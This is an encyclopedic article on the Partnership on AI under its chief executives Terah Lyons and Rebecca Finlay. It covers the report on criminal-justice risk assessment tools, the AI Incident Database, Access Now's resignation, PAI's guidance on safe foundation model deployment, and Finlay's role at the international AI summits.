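# Terah Lyons and Rebecca Finlay, the chief executives of the Partnership on AI

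## The founding of PAI and Terah Lyons's tenure, 2016 to January 2021

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit organisation in which technology companies, universities, media organisations and civil society groups, such as charities, rights groups and policy institutes, try to agree on responsible ways to build and use artificial intelligence. Companies and philanthropies fund PAI, and a board of directors appoints its chief executive. Terah Lyons, the founding executive director, held that job from October 2017 to 31 January 2021, and Rebecca Finlay has held it since then. PAI cannot require its member organisations, which it calls Partners, to follow its recommendations, even those they helped to draft.

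Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Google, along with Google's subsidiary DeepMind, announced PAI on 28 September 2016 at IBM's Watson headquarters in New York. In their press release, which appeared in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), they said PAI would aim to advance public understanding of AI and formulate best practices for the field. They also promised to invite academics, nonprofits and specialists in policy and ethics onto the board. The idea had grown out of conversations among their research scientists, according to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership*, and the founders said they would not use PAI to lobby governments for the time being. They pledged funding for several years but did not disclose the amount. Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* quoted a description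 of the planned nonprofit as "fiercely independent".

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) described PAI as funded by technology companies and governed by a board split between corporate Partners and civil society nonprofits. Sean McGregor, a machine learning engineer, represented one of those nonprofits, the XPRIZE Foundation. McGregor wrote that the split makes it hard for PAI to tell anyone what to do. In 2018 Google released a set of images and a competition meant to reduce bias in computer vision, the software that recognises what is in a picture. A PAI working group briefly considered endorsing the effort but could not, because its members disagreed about whether anyone should be improving computer vision for use on people at all. McGregor thought such arguments were both PAI's great weakness and its greatest asset, because people with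 opposed views had to listen to each other and could sometimes move slightly closer to agreement.

### Lyons's appointment and her views

Before leading PAI, Lyons advised the US Chief Technology Officer in the Obama White House and co-directed the Future of Artificial Intelligence Initiative. The initiative consulted a range of groups, including industry, researchers, civil society and representatives of foreign governments, and produced a series of reports on AI's benefits and risks. *Terah Lyons*, a profile from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), credits her with leading work on the first federal domestic policy strategy on AI. She left government in March 2017 and spent the following months as a technology policy fellow at the Mozilla Foundation.

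The Partnership on AI announced her appointment that October along with 21 new Partners, who joined an existing 32. Seventeen of the 21 were nonprofits or academic bodies, including Amnesty International, the AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute. The other four were the companies Accenture, Affectiva, Element AI and Nvidia. Lyons's first tasks were to set up a steering committee, draw up a list of priorities, and form working groups to study and write best practices.

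Lyons published an essay the same week, which Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Taps Obama Administration Tech Adviser as Director* quoted at length. She wrote that algorithms were already making decisions about medical diagnoses, car insurance premiums and criminal risk scores, while the ability to measure the consequences was "still immature". She worried in particular that poor training data could harm people who were already marginalised.

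*Game Changers* (2018), a hearing transcript from the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, is the fullest primary record of Lyons's views from these years. She testified before the committee's Subcommittee on Information Technology on 18 April 2018, alongside Jack Clark of OpenAI, Gary Shapiro of the Consumer Technology Association and Ben Buchanan of Harvard. "Good intentions too are not enough to ensure positive outcomes," she said. She argued that developers had to engage with the people their systems would affect, and that the public needed enough information to hold technologists to account. Asked about bias, she said it could lie in the data that goes into a system, in the algorithm and the make-up of the team that builds it, and in the results, which can fall hardest on communities that had no part in the design.

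Lyons held back on several other questions, nearly always for reasons to do with PAI. Will Hurd, the subcommittee's chairman, asked whether courts and jails should use algorithms to predict who will commit a crime. Lyons replied that PAI had not yet formulated a position, but she thought any such discussion should be required to include the affected communities. Darrell Issa, another member, asked about legal safe harbours for companies that follow best practices. She had no comment on safe harbours, but said that nobody could settle the "guardrails" for AI without involving policymakers. Her personal guess for when AI would handle general tasks instead of narrow ones was "probably decades", and she noted that PAI's own members disagreed. She also said that a central project was to turn PAI's eight tenets, a broad code of conduct for its Partners, into something developers could practise.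 Eighteen months after its founding, PAI had three of its six planned working groups.

By the end of Lyons's tenure, PAI's work had grown to include five programmes, which Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who chaired the board, listed in his half of *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair*. The programme on fairness, transparency and accountability produced the criminal justice report. The safety-critical AI programme produced the AI Incident Database and the work on publication norms. ABOUT ML covered the documentation of machine learning systems. A labour programme brought in economists and worker organisations, produced a framework for workforce wellbeing and studied the conditions of people who label training data. A media programme tested how audiences respond to labels on manipulated images and video.

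### The report on risk assessment tools

In criminal justice, a risk assessment tool is a statistical model that uses facts about a defendant, such as age, criminal history and answers to a questionnaire, to score the chance of a later event, usually a missed court date or a new arrest. Judges in many parts of the United States see these scores when they decide whether to hold someone before trial. California's Senate Bill 10 would have abolished money bail and made the tools mandatory. The bill prompted PAI to take up the subject, but a ballot measure funded by the bail bonds industry put the law on hold before PAI finished its work.

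PAI published its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* on 26 April 2019. Between 30 and 40 Partners contributed text or suggestions, but PAI warned readers not to take the report as the view of any particular member. PAI set ten requirements for using the tools responsibly and called them largely unfulfilled.

| | Requirement | PAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
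| 1 | Training data must measure the intended outcome | Records show arrests and convictions, not crimes committed |
| 2 | Developers must measure and reduce bias in the model | Other variables stand in for race even when race is left out |
| 3 | One score must not mix several outcomes | A missed court date and a new offence have different causes and remedies |
| 4 | Users must be able to interpret predictions easily | Judges can misread what a risk category means |
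| 5 | Tools should give confidence estimates | An estimate of 60% can conceal a range from 30% to 90% |
| 6 | Users must attend training | Clerks make input errors and judges over-trust machine output |
| 7 | Policymakers must check that tools reflect public goals | The cut-off for "high risk" determines how many people stay in jail |
| 8 | Designs and training data must be open to criticism | Trade secrecy prevents outside review |
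| 9 | Tools must keep reproducible records | Defendants need them to contest a score |
| 10 | Jurisdictions must audit the tools in use | Crime, policing and court culture vary from place to place |

The existing tools fell furthest short of the first requirement. Nobody has a record of who committed crimes, so developers train the tools on arrests. But police arrest some groups far more than others for the same conduct. PAI's example was marijuana possession. Black and white Americans report similar use, but Black Americans are much more likely to be arrested. A model that predicts arrests accurately will reproduce this disparity. Correcting for it would require a second source of data, such as victim surveys, and an accepted way to check that the correction had worked, but PAI knew of no tool built that way.

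The second requirement is mathematically difficult because a tool generally cannot meet two natural standards of fairness at once. One is calibration within groups, which means that a given score indicates the same chance of reoffending whoever receives it. The other is an equal false positive rate, which means that people who would not reoffend face the same chance of being wrongly labelled high risk in every group. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 60% of those labelled high risk reoffend and 20% of those labelled low risk do. In the first group, the tool labels 50 people high risk. Twenty of them will not reoffend, out of 60 people in the whole group who will not, so the false positive rate is 33%. In the second group, the tool labels only 20 people high risk. Eight of them will not reoffend, out of 72, so the rate is 11%. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but people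 who would not reoffend are three times as likely to be labelled high risk in the first. Choosing between the two standards is a question of law and ethics, which is why PAI did not want toolmakers to settle it alone.

Judges may also misread the scores. Most people would take a five on a five-point scale to mean a risk of 80% or more, but PAI cited a study of one pretrial tool in which only 35% of defendants in the top category missed court or were rearrested before trial.

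PAI concluded that no existing tool would meet properly set standards on all ten points. It said courts should not use the tools alone to detain anyone or keep anyone in detention. Using them to release more people automatically might be reasonable, it said, since a mistake there does not lock anybody up without a hearing. In its press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), PAI said policymakers should either avoid using the tools for decisions to incarcerate or find a way to meet the requirements.

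Nearly all the experts PAI consulted thought the current tools were not ready, but they disagreed about whether better data and statistics could ever justify detaining a person on a score without an individual hearing. The Partners did not resolve this disagreement. Some objected in principle, because a score describes what other people with similar features have done. Defenders of the tools often reply that judges are biased too, and that a tool only needs to do better than they do. PAI took that comparison seriously but preferred to compare the tools with other reforms a state could adopt with the same effort.

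Leaving both options open had a drawback, because Arnold Ventures could endorse PAI's recommendations and still defend the tools. The philanthropy, which describes itself as a leader in studying and implementing pretrial risk assessment, published its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019) within days. It agreed with PAI's principles but continued to defend validated tools as a data-driven alternative to bail schedules. Some of PAI's members had foreseen something like this and worried that officials would write standards that were easy to meet. Still, the recommendations are the clearest case of PAI taking a strong position under Lyons, who a year earlier had been unable to give Congress any PAI view on the subject.

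### The AI Incident Database

PAI launched the AI Incident Database on 18 November 2020, about ten weeks before Lyons left. McGregor built it and wrote PAI's launch post, *When AI Systems Fail*. One model was aviation, where investigators have recorded crashes and near misses in a shared archive for decades, and fatalities per passenger mile have fallen about eightyfold since 1970. AI developers had only a few private lists of links. The other model was Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the numbering system for computer security flaws, which gives each flaw a single identifier that everyone can cite.

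The editors define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. "Alleged" means that the editors need a credible report, not a court's finding. "Near harm" covers cases where harm was avoided by luck, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. If harm has yet to occur or come to light, the editors file an "issue" instead. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) called these "incidents waiting to happen" in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*.

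Anyone can submit a link to a published report, usually a news story. An editor reviews it and either opens a new incident or adds the report to an existing one, so all coverage of an event is filed under one number. The crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, incident 3, had 18 reports at launch. McGregor wanted multiple reports so that readers could see how accounts of the same failure disagree. He left incidents untitled at first because companies and nonprofits would have struggled to agree on titles. He left classification to outsiders, who could each add their own scheme of categories. The design follows from the trouble PAI had over the Google competition, since an archive that holds every account does not require the Partners to endorse one.

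Some cases are hard to record as separate incidents. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm wrongly accused families of fraud, and many children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues, who include the database's editors, could not say when that incident began or ended, or whether it was one incident or thousands. A translation system that makes the same mistake for many users poses a similar problem, and the editors proposed filing such repeats as "variants" of a known incident. Harms spread thinly over a whole society, such as the effects of a recommendation algorithm, are even harder to record.

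The AI Incident Database now belongs to a separate steward, the Responsible AI Collaborative. It has grown from more than 1,000 reports at launch to more than 3,000 reports on over 750 incidents in 2024. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new incident numbers from May to July 2026, the last of them 1618. McGregor had hoped above all to reach product managers, risk officers and engineers, but the database's use by researchers is more visible. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) compares all 874 incidents then on file with the failures that developers said they worried about. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes work on software to match new reports to existing incidents, a job McGregor had expected to need better tools. At MIT, the project that publishes the *Harm Taxonomy* uses a language model to grade the severity of each incident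 across 13 kinds of harm.

MIT also warns users that reporting is voluntary, which skews the sample. A rising count therefore doesn't necessarily mean a rising rate of failure. The database records incidents that journalists noticed and somebody submitted, and people have presumably noticed and submitted more of them as AI has become news. It is good evidence that a type of failure can happen, but not of how often it does.

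### ABOUT ML and publication norms

ABOUT ML was PAI's attempt to get developers to write down what is in their systems. Its staff worked with Partners to develop and test documentation practices for machine learning, collected examples that companies were already using, and began a study of how to include a wider range of people in development. It also paid for McGregor's work on the incident database. The ABOUT ML team planned to review the failures recorded there for questions that developers should answer in their documentation.

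PAI's work on publication norms concerned whether and how researchers should release findings that others could misuse. Clark had raised the idea at the 2018 hearing, where he suggested that researchers assess the downsides of their work as well as the upsides and make that assessment part of the public discussion. PAI took this up within its safety programme. It later cited its recommendations on responsible publication, along with ABOUT ML and the incident database, in comments to NIST, the US standards agency.

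### Access Now's resignation

Neither of those efforts could require a company to do anything, and on 13 October 2020 Access Now, an international digital rights organisation and a Partner, said publicly that this was not good enough. In its announcement on joining about a year earlier, Access Now had called ethical principles only a first step and said it wanted binding safeguards to follow.

Access Now made two complaints in its resignation letter. First, it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" or got them to consult civil society systematically, and it saw the role of civil society inside PAI shrinking. Second, it wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and it recognised that PAI would never call for one because its members were so divided.

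In an interview with VentureBeat, a technology news site, Lyons responded that changing industry practice takes a long time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She saw early results in "incremental choices" by corporate members, and cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a challenge, overseen by PAI, to detect deepfakes, convincing fake videos made with AI. She added that PAI's fairness work had influenced how companies dealt with fairness internally, but declined to name them. PAI chose its subjects case by case, according to where it could have the most impact. It had published an educational resource on facial recognition without taking a side on the technology.

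Lyons's evidence of influence is thin. Joining a technical competition is not a change in how a company treats its users, and outsiders cannot check a claim about unnamed firms. VentureBeat noted that PAI rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, so even a real effect would have been difficult to trace. Access Now gave its judgement after one year's membership and described no occasion on which a company had dismissed civil society's views. Its remark about a shrinking role seems inconsistent with the membership list, since over half of PAI's 100-odd Partners were by then nonprofit, civic or human rights groups. But a majority of the membership does not guarantee influence, and a member organisation is better placed than someone reading the list to know whose views were heard.

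The second complaint holds up better. PAI had told courts not to rely on risk scores for detention, which placed demands on public authorities and the makers of specialised tools. But Amazon and Microsoft, both founders of PAI, were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, while Amnesty International and the American Civil Liberties Union, also Partners, had led or supported campaigns to ban it. PAI published a primer on the subject. Lyons's explanation, that PAI goes where it can do most good, may well be sincere, but an organisation that could not get its members to agree would probably say the same. Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of the technology to US police in June 2020, during the largest protests in the country's history, and Lyons did not list the decision among PAI's results.

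### Departure

Two months after the Access Now letter, on 16 December 2020, Lyons and Horvitz announced that she would leave on 31 January 2021. She cited "a new opportunity" and time for personal commitments, and neither mentioned the dispute. Lyons wrote that PAI had gone from "an experiment in multi-stakeholder design to a lasting institution". Horvitz named Finlay, a board member, as acting director while the board searched for a successor. HumanX's *Terah Lyons*, a speaker page for a 2025 technology conference, lists her as managing director and global head of AI policy at JPMorgan Chase.

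## Rebecca Finlay's appointment and PAI's guidance on foundation models, 2021 to 2024

Finlay came to PAI from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a global research organisation. She started out in the private sector, where her jobs included running partnership marketing for Bank One International, according to PAI's *Rebecca Finlay*. In 2014 she set up a practice at CIFAR that brought researchers together with people from industry, health care, government and civil society. Three years later she launched CIFAR's AI & Society programme, which supported international working groups, according to Constellation Research's *Rebecca Finlay*. Responsible AI UK's *Rebecca Finlay* calls the programme one of the first international, multistakeholder initiatives (involving companies, academics and civil society) on AI's impact on society.

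Finlay joined PAI's board in early 2020 and was a director when Access Now resigned that October. In February 2021 she became acting executive director, and in October the board appointed her chief executive. In *Rebecca Finlay named as CEO*, Horvitz told Partners that the vote was unanimous and followed an international search. He credited her with consulting widely on a new strategic plan and focusing PAI on the programmes with the most impact.

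### The guidance on foundation models

PAI's largest piece of work on advanced AI in these years was a set of recommendations for companies that build foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many uses. PAI's steering committee on safety-critical AI began meeting to discuss the subject in 2022, and drafting started with a workshop at IBM's invitation in April 2023. Madhulika Srikumar, PAI's lead for AI safety, ran the project, and people from more than 40 institutions took part. PAI (2023) released the recommendations for public comment in London on 24 October 2023, a week before the British government's AI safety summit.

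*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* names 15 members of the working group. Eight worked for Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and two for PAI. The other five came from research centres and policy institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The companies therefore played a large part in writing recommendations for themselves. They had not promised to follow the recommendations, since PAI warned that the text did not represent the views of any contributor or organisation. Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union, who sat on the steering committee, supported the guidance but said that updated regulation was also urgently needed.

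A developer uses the guidance by answering questions on PAI's website. The first is how capable the model is, and there are three tiers:

- **Specialised:** models for a narrow task with little potential for harm, such as generating music.
- **Advanced:** general chatbots, models that produce realistic images or speech, and scientific models that somebody could misuse.
- **Frontier:** models significantly more capable than anything then available.

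PAI advised developers who were unsure to choose the higher tier. It listed GPT-4, Claude and Llama as examples of the advanced tier and named no existing product as a frontier model, so its strictest recommendations applied mostly to models that nobody had released yet. One sign of a frontier model was that its provider let it carry out commands in the real world. Commercial AI products now commonly do this, so a developer who applied the test literally today would put many everyday products in the top tier.

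Next the developer chooses a type of release. With open access, anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. With restricted access, people can use the model only through a service the developer controls. With closed development, only the developer and a few outside testers can use the model. In a research release, the developer shares limited work to demonstrate an idea. A developer that makes a major update should go through the process again.

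The website then shows which of the 22 guidelines apply. Five concern research and development, six the period before release, four the period after release, and seven the model's wider effects on society. Most include baseline practices, which PAI calls suggested minimums, and recommended practices that go further. Ten guidelines apply to an open music generator, 19 to an advanced chatbot, whether or not its maker releases the weights, and all 22 to a frontier model with restricted access.

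The three extra guidelines for frontier developers are the most demanding. Before research begins, the developer should write a "pre-systems card" setting out its plans for training data, testing and safety evaluation. PAI also recommends a safety case, a written argument that the model is safe enough to develop. The developer should then forecast the model's abilities, build smaller versions first, and try the full model in limited settings before releasing it widely. Finally, it should assess whether the model could severely damage the labour market, and set a threshold in advance for disclosing that risk.

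PAI also tightened some other guidelines at this level. For example, outside evaluators should get enough access, computing power and time to test a frontier model properly before its release. Developers should publish a "key ingredient list", which can include the computing power used, the number of parameters and the approach to training data. They may withhold details that would carry a sufficient risk of harm, but PAI left that judgment to them.

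PAI gives much less guidance for two combinations of model and release type. It has no list of guidelines for open frontier models, only advice to start with restricted access and consider openness once adequate safeguards exist. For frontier models that stay inside a company, PAI's checklist for closed development (2024) has eight guidelines. It retains red-teaming, in which outside experts try to make the model misbehave, but drops monitoring, incident reporting and the pre-systems card. Dropping monitoring is hard to justify. Keeping a model from the public reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but employees still can, and the model can still fail in whatever work the company gives it.

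### An open release compared with a company's own service

Two chatbots about as capable as the leading ones of 2023 would both fall in the advanced tier of PAI's guidance, even if one company put its model's weights online for anyone to download and the other kept them on its own servers and sold access. Both companies would get the same 19 guidelines, including outside evaluation and red-teaming, but the practices under some of them would differ.

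| | Open release | Company's own service |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Also test whether further training could undo the safety features | Test the model as the company will offer it |
| Preventing misuse | Publish a licence that bans harmful uses, and build in safety features that are hard to remove | Set terms of use, check customers' identity, limit the rate of use and filter content |
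| Watching for problems | Follow user feedback in public forums and code repositories | Monitor the deployed model continuously |
| Withdrawing the model | Stop hosting it, or change the licence | Restrict its uses, suspend it or retire it |

If criminals use both chatbots to write fraudulent messages, the second company can block their accounts, narrow the permitted uses or shut the model down. The first company can take down its own copy, but other copies will keep running on other people's computers. PAI says the original developer then effectively cannot decommission systems that others have built.

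An open developer therefore has to do nearly all of its safety work before release, and relies heavily on safety features that people cannot remove afterwards. In 2023, PAI suggested these features as a baseline practice for open models, although nobody yet knew how to build them reliably. A year later, in its checklist for open models, part of the *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), PAI acknowledged that research on such features was still at a fairly early stage and told developers to invest in it.

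### The comment period and the work on open models

Comments closed on 15 January 2024. PAI had expected to publish an updated version that spring, but the main additions came in July and November. PAI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* explains that commenters wanted the guidance to cover more than the companies that train models, because many other organisations now adapt and distribute them. PAI responded with recommendations for those organisations and with separate printable checklists for open models, frontier models with restricted access and closed frontier models. The core guidance barely changed. PAI's checklist for restricted frontier models (2024) contains the same 22 guidelines as the draft.

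The work on open models came out of a workshop that PAI held on 11 April 2024 with GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code. In *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024), GitHub counted about 1.6 million repositories on its site with open source AI components, so it had a direct interest in what PAI would ask of hosting services. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024) wrote up the results in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*. They thanked people from Microsoft, IBM, Cohere, Mozilla, the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, but named nobody from Meta, the developer of Llama, or from Hugging Face or Civitai, two of the three hosting services they listed as examples.

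A value chain, in their sense, is everyone involved in building a model and getting it to users. It starts with the suppliers of computing power and data, followed by the developer that trains the model. Hosting services make the model available, and "adapters" retrain it for particular purposes. Application developers build it into products, which reach users through app stores and social media. The order can vary, and one company may do several of these jobs.

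Their example of sexual images made without the subject's consent shows why the map is useful. The original developer can screen such material out of the training data, and adapters can add filters. A hosting service can remove models tailored to produce these images. An application developer can detect attempts to make them and let users report them, while a social network can limit the spread of images that get through. No single step is enough, because someone with the weights can undo a filter, and a hosting service can't monitor people who run the model at home.

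Srikumar and colleagues listed 15 measures of this kind, ten to prevent harm, two to detect it and three to respond to it, and named the organisations best placed to carry out each. They acknowledged that licences are difficult to enforce once copies circulate, and that strict ones may push users towards models with fewer safeguards. They also noted that hosting services can discipline people who upload models under an account more easily than people who download them, and that no robust way of watermarking AI-written text existed, for open or closed models. They distinguished deliberate misuse from recklessness by people who don't know better. Good documentation helps with recklessness but will not stop someone who wants to cause harm, so they also called for defences outside the AI industry, such as security protocols in biological laboratories.

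Srikumar and colleagues credited open models with helping competition, accountability and safety research, and did not conclude that companies should stop releasing weights. They suggested that developers widen access in stages or release some components without the weights. They also admitted that nobody had yet set out the level of risk at which a developer should refuse to release a model openly. PAI had listed many precautions but could not answer this question, which was the most important one about open models.

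Finlay's statement at the 2023 launch was about safety. She praised the "collectively built guardrails" but did not mention open release. Srikumar spoke of balancing safety with choice and innovation through "both open and restricted release approaches". Joelle Pineau, a vice-president at Meta and vice-chair of PAI's board, went further and recommended the guidance as a framework for building models "through an open approach". The position on open models is therefore attributable to PAI, not to Finlay personally. She has argued for a different kind of openness. In a podcast summarised in Poddtoppen's *Sharing AI Mistakes*, she called on organisations to disclose what went wrong when they adopted AI, so that others could avoid the same errors.

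### Eight policy frameworks compared

While PAI was revising its voluntary guidance, governments were writing rules. *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* (Howell and Ifayemi, 2024) compared what eight policy frameworks required developers of foundation models to document for regulators, other developers and the public. Four were international: the OECD's AI principles, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, the Council of Europe's AI convention and the commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024. The others were the EU's AI Act, the British government's white paper and, from the United States, President Biden's executive order on AI and NIST's risk management framework.

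Documentation was a common feature of the frameworks, but most gave little detail about the documents' content or form. Howell and Ifayemi found few serious conflicts because vague requirements rarely contradict each other. They expected trouble once officials filled in the details, especially under the EU's act.

EU and American rules already differed on which models they covered. The EU presumed that a model posed "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, while the American order set its reporting threshold at 10^26. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would have had extra duties in Europe but no duty to report in the United States. This mismatch ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but it illustrates why Howell and Ifayemi wanted governments to agree on which models to cover before agreeing on the paperwork.

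They also wanted standard formats, especially for describing training data, and more money and expertise to help civil society groups and poorer countries take part in writing standards. They warned that governments could easily reach agreement by settling on the weakest requirements. PAI included its own guidance in the report's comparison tables. The guidance compares well on what companies should do before developing a model, where PAI wanted a written plan for testing and the EU and US rules mainly required companies to notify the government. However, PAI's guidance was voluntary, unlike the EU's act, which was law.

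### The Synthetic Media Framework

PAI used its Synthetic Media Framework, formally *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, to make companies report on how they applied its recommendations. Synthetic media means generated or altered audio, images and video, often made with AI. The framework covers consent, harmful and responsible uses, and ways to tell audiences that content is AI-made. PAI launched it in February 2023 with ten supporters, including Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI and TikTok. Google, Meta and Microsoft joined later.

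In an interview with the Content Authenticity Initiative, *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?*, PAI said it required all 18 signatories to contribute a case study on how they had applied the framework. PAI's *Towards Responsible AI Content* reports that 16 case studies were published in 2024. Ten by supporters and one by PAI appeared in March, and five more followed in November. Google, Meedan and Code for Africa later supplied the last three supporters' case studies.

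PAI's *From Principles to Practices* (2024) includes cases about two broadcasters that considered using AI to hide a news source's identity. The BBC went ahead, while CBC News in Canada decided against it. D-ID, an AI video company, described how it got consent to recreate victims of domestic violence. Meta's case concerns the "Made with AI" label it introduced in May 2024. Meta found that the label was also being applied to content with only minor AI edits, and changed its approach after feedback from users.

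A case study like Meta's is good evidence that a problem occurred, because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing one. The case studies also put a company's reasons and policies on the public record under its name, so journalists and campaigners can later compare them with what the company does. This is an improvement on 2020, when Lyons told VentureBeat that PAI had influenced companies but would not name them.

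The cases are much weaker evidence that the framework changed anything. Each supporter described its own conduct, and may have made the same decision without PAI. The BBC and CBC both supported the framework but reached opposite conclusions, which suggests that it helped them think through the question without settling it. One case also can't show how often a policy works. An outsider judging Bumble's measures against AI-generated dating profiles would need to know how many fake profiles still got through, preferably from someone other than Bumble. The supporters were also volunteers, and the makers of apps that produce fake nude images did not sign up.

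PAI's 2023 draft guidance on foundation models included a plan to collect yearly case examples for that guidance too. PAI has since also tried checking companies from the outside. For a 2026 report, described in AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to measure how well 13 developers were documenting the effects of their models. They still relied largely on public information, but the companies no longer chose which part of their conduct to write about.

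## Finlay and PAI at the international AI summits, 2023 to 2026

A week after PAI released its draft guidance on foundation models, Finlay went to Bletchley Park in England for the first in a series of international summits on AI. The British government had invited representatives of 27 other countries, along with AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. Later summits took place in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and Geneva will host the next in 2027. Finlay chaired a discussion at Bletchley, by her own account helped steer the Paris summit, and opened a PAI session in New Delhi. There is no evidence that she took part in Seoul.

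### Bletchley Park, November 2023

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the summit, participants held eight roundtables behind closed doors. Government ministers or advisers chaired four of them. The other chairs were Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Marietje Schaake of Stanford, Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, and Finlay. Her group, Roundtable 6, discussed what national policymakers should do about AI's risks and opportunities. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) lists six conclusions from it:

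1. Governments everywhere have an interest in realising the benefits of AI and managing its risks.
2. They should address existing risks as well as emerging ones, including misuse, loss of control and wider harms to society, and keep their measures proportionate.
3. Regulation and innovation should go together. Product safety laws can encourage innovation, and so can sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.
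4. Policymakers need a deeper understanding of what AI can do and how people use it, and must work out what the new AI safety institutes are for.
5. AI crosses borders, so governments should work together even where their circumstances differ. Many need more expertise, which shared resources and compatible standards could help to provide.
6. Governance should be fast and flexible, but governments must also narrow the digital divide, through education for example, and keep the public's trust.

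Few governments would object to any of this. The roundtable's brief had also included monitoring, accountability, licensing and open-source models, but none of these appear in its six conclusions. Some other groups were bolder. The roundtable on loss of control, chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, concluded that it might be suitable to restrict or even pause some frontier development. Zeng's group was particularly concerned that open models could enable misuse. The organisers kept the press out of the rooms, so outsiders can't tell whether Finlay's group disagreed about licensing or never discussed it.

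The British government discussed the conclusions with each chair and published them as a summary of the day, "not as a UK government policy document". Finlay therefore had some say in the wording, but the six points are not her personal programme. She came closer to setting out her own in a PAI blog post, *UK AI Safety Summit*, where she wrote that her group had seen the need to avoid "binary choices" between regulation and innovation, and between current and future harms. This matches the second and third conclusions.

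Finlay gave civil society a larger role than the published summary did, as its six conclusions are almost entirely about governments. She wanted civil society organisations to make sure that governments supported open research in the public interest, and that companies met their obligations on safe releases and outside oversight. She thought the organisations could do this with money from a $200 million philanthropic initiative that Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, had announced in London that week.

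Finlay was impressed that governments "not often around the usual AI tables" had come to Bletchley, but she wrote that such gatherings always reminded her of "who is not in the room", without saying whom she meant. She welcomed the AI Fringe, a parallel programme of events that brought together 25 organisations, and hoped later summits would have a similar programme. PAI was one of the Fringe's partners.

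Trade unions and civil society groups, however, called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit*, partly because big technology companies dominated it and it excluded workers. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, wanted future summits to include unions, "ordinary people" and more voices from the Global South. She also said that companies presenting their own safety policies were "a bit like school kids marking their own homework". Her remark could also apply to PAI's guidance, which companies had helped to write.

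Shortly before the summit, Finlay had appeared on a London Futurists podcast episode, *How to make AI safe*. The episode page describes her as "no doubt hoping" that the delegates would make PAI's guidance the basis for global self-regulation of the industry. They did not. The conclusions of her own roundtable do not mention the guidance, and in her blog post she simply asked readers to comment on the draft.

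### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit together on 21 and 22 May 2024, partly online. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, among the participants, but not PAI. No evidence has emerged that Finlay took part in another capacity, in person or online, or that she attended the separate AI Global Forum held alongside the summit. The forum had mostly the same participants as the summit, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by CSIS, an American think tank, so she is unlikely to have attended only the forum.

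Seoul was a much smaller event than Bletchley, so PAI's absence was not necessarily a snub. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the list of attendees for Bletchley, has 46 names under academia and civil society, compared with nine on the Seoul list. The number of companies and industry bodies fell less steeply, from 40 to 18.

That same week PAI published a statement, *Meaningful AI Policy Requires Inclusive, Multistakeholder Participation*. In it, PAI described the Seoul summit as a meeting of world leaders and did not claim to have attended. To show how rarely civil society was heard, PAI cited the Bletchley summit, where Finlay had been "one of a small number of civil society voices". The statement refers to her in the third person, so its criticisms are PAI's and not necessarily hers.

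PAI mainly criticized a roadmap for AI policy that a bipartisan group of US senators had published the week before. The roadmap called for billions of dollars for innovation. The senators had held nine forums and heard from witnesses inside and outside industry, but PAI thought the roadmap put industry's priority first. More than a dozen civil society groups responded with a "shadow report" that called for swift legislation on matters such as racial justice, surveillance and climate change. PAI did not adopt their demands, but it asked how senators who had listened to so many people could produce a roadmap so far from what civil society wanted.

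This was a fair question, but Access Now had raised a similar one about PAI when it resigned from the partnership in 2020. PAI's answer in 2024 was largely to urge policymakers to learn from how it brought sectors together, citing two listening sessions it had held in March between its Partners and NIST. But the senators had brought different sectors together too, and PAI did not explain what would stop industry's priorities from winning in a process like its own.

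The statement also criticised the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which originated at Bletchley. PAI welcomed the international collaboration behind the report but objected that the remedies it proposed were all technical. PAI wanted a sociotechnical approach, one that considers an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it or are affected by it. Its example was the labelling of AI-generated content. If only some of this content is labelled, viewers may assume that everything else is authentic, so PAI wanted public education to accompany the labels.

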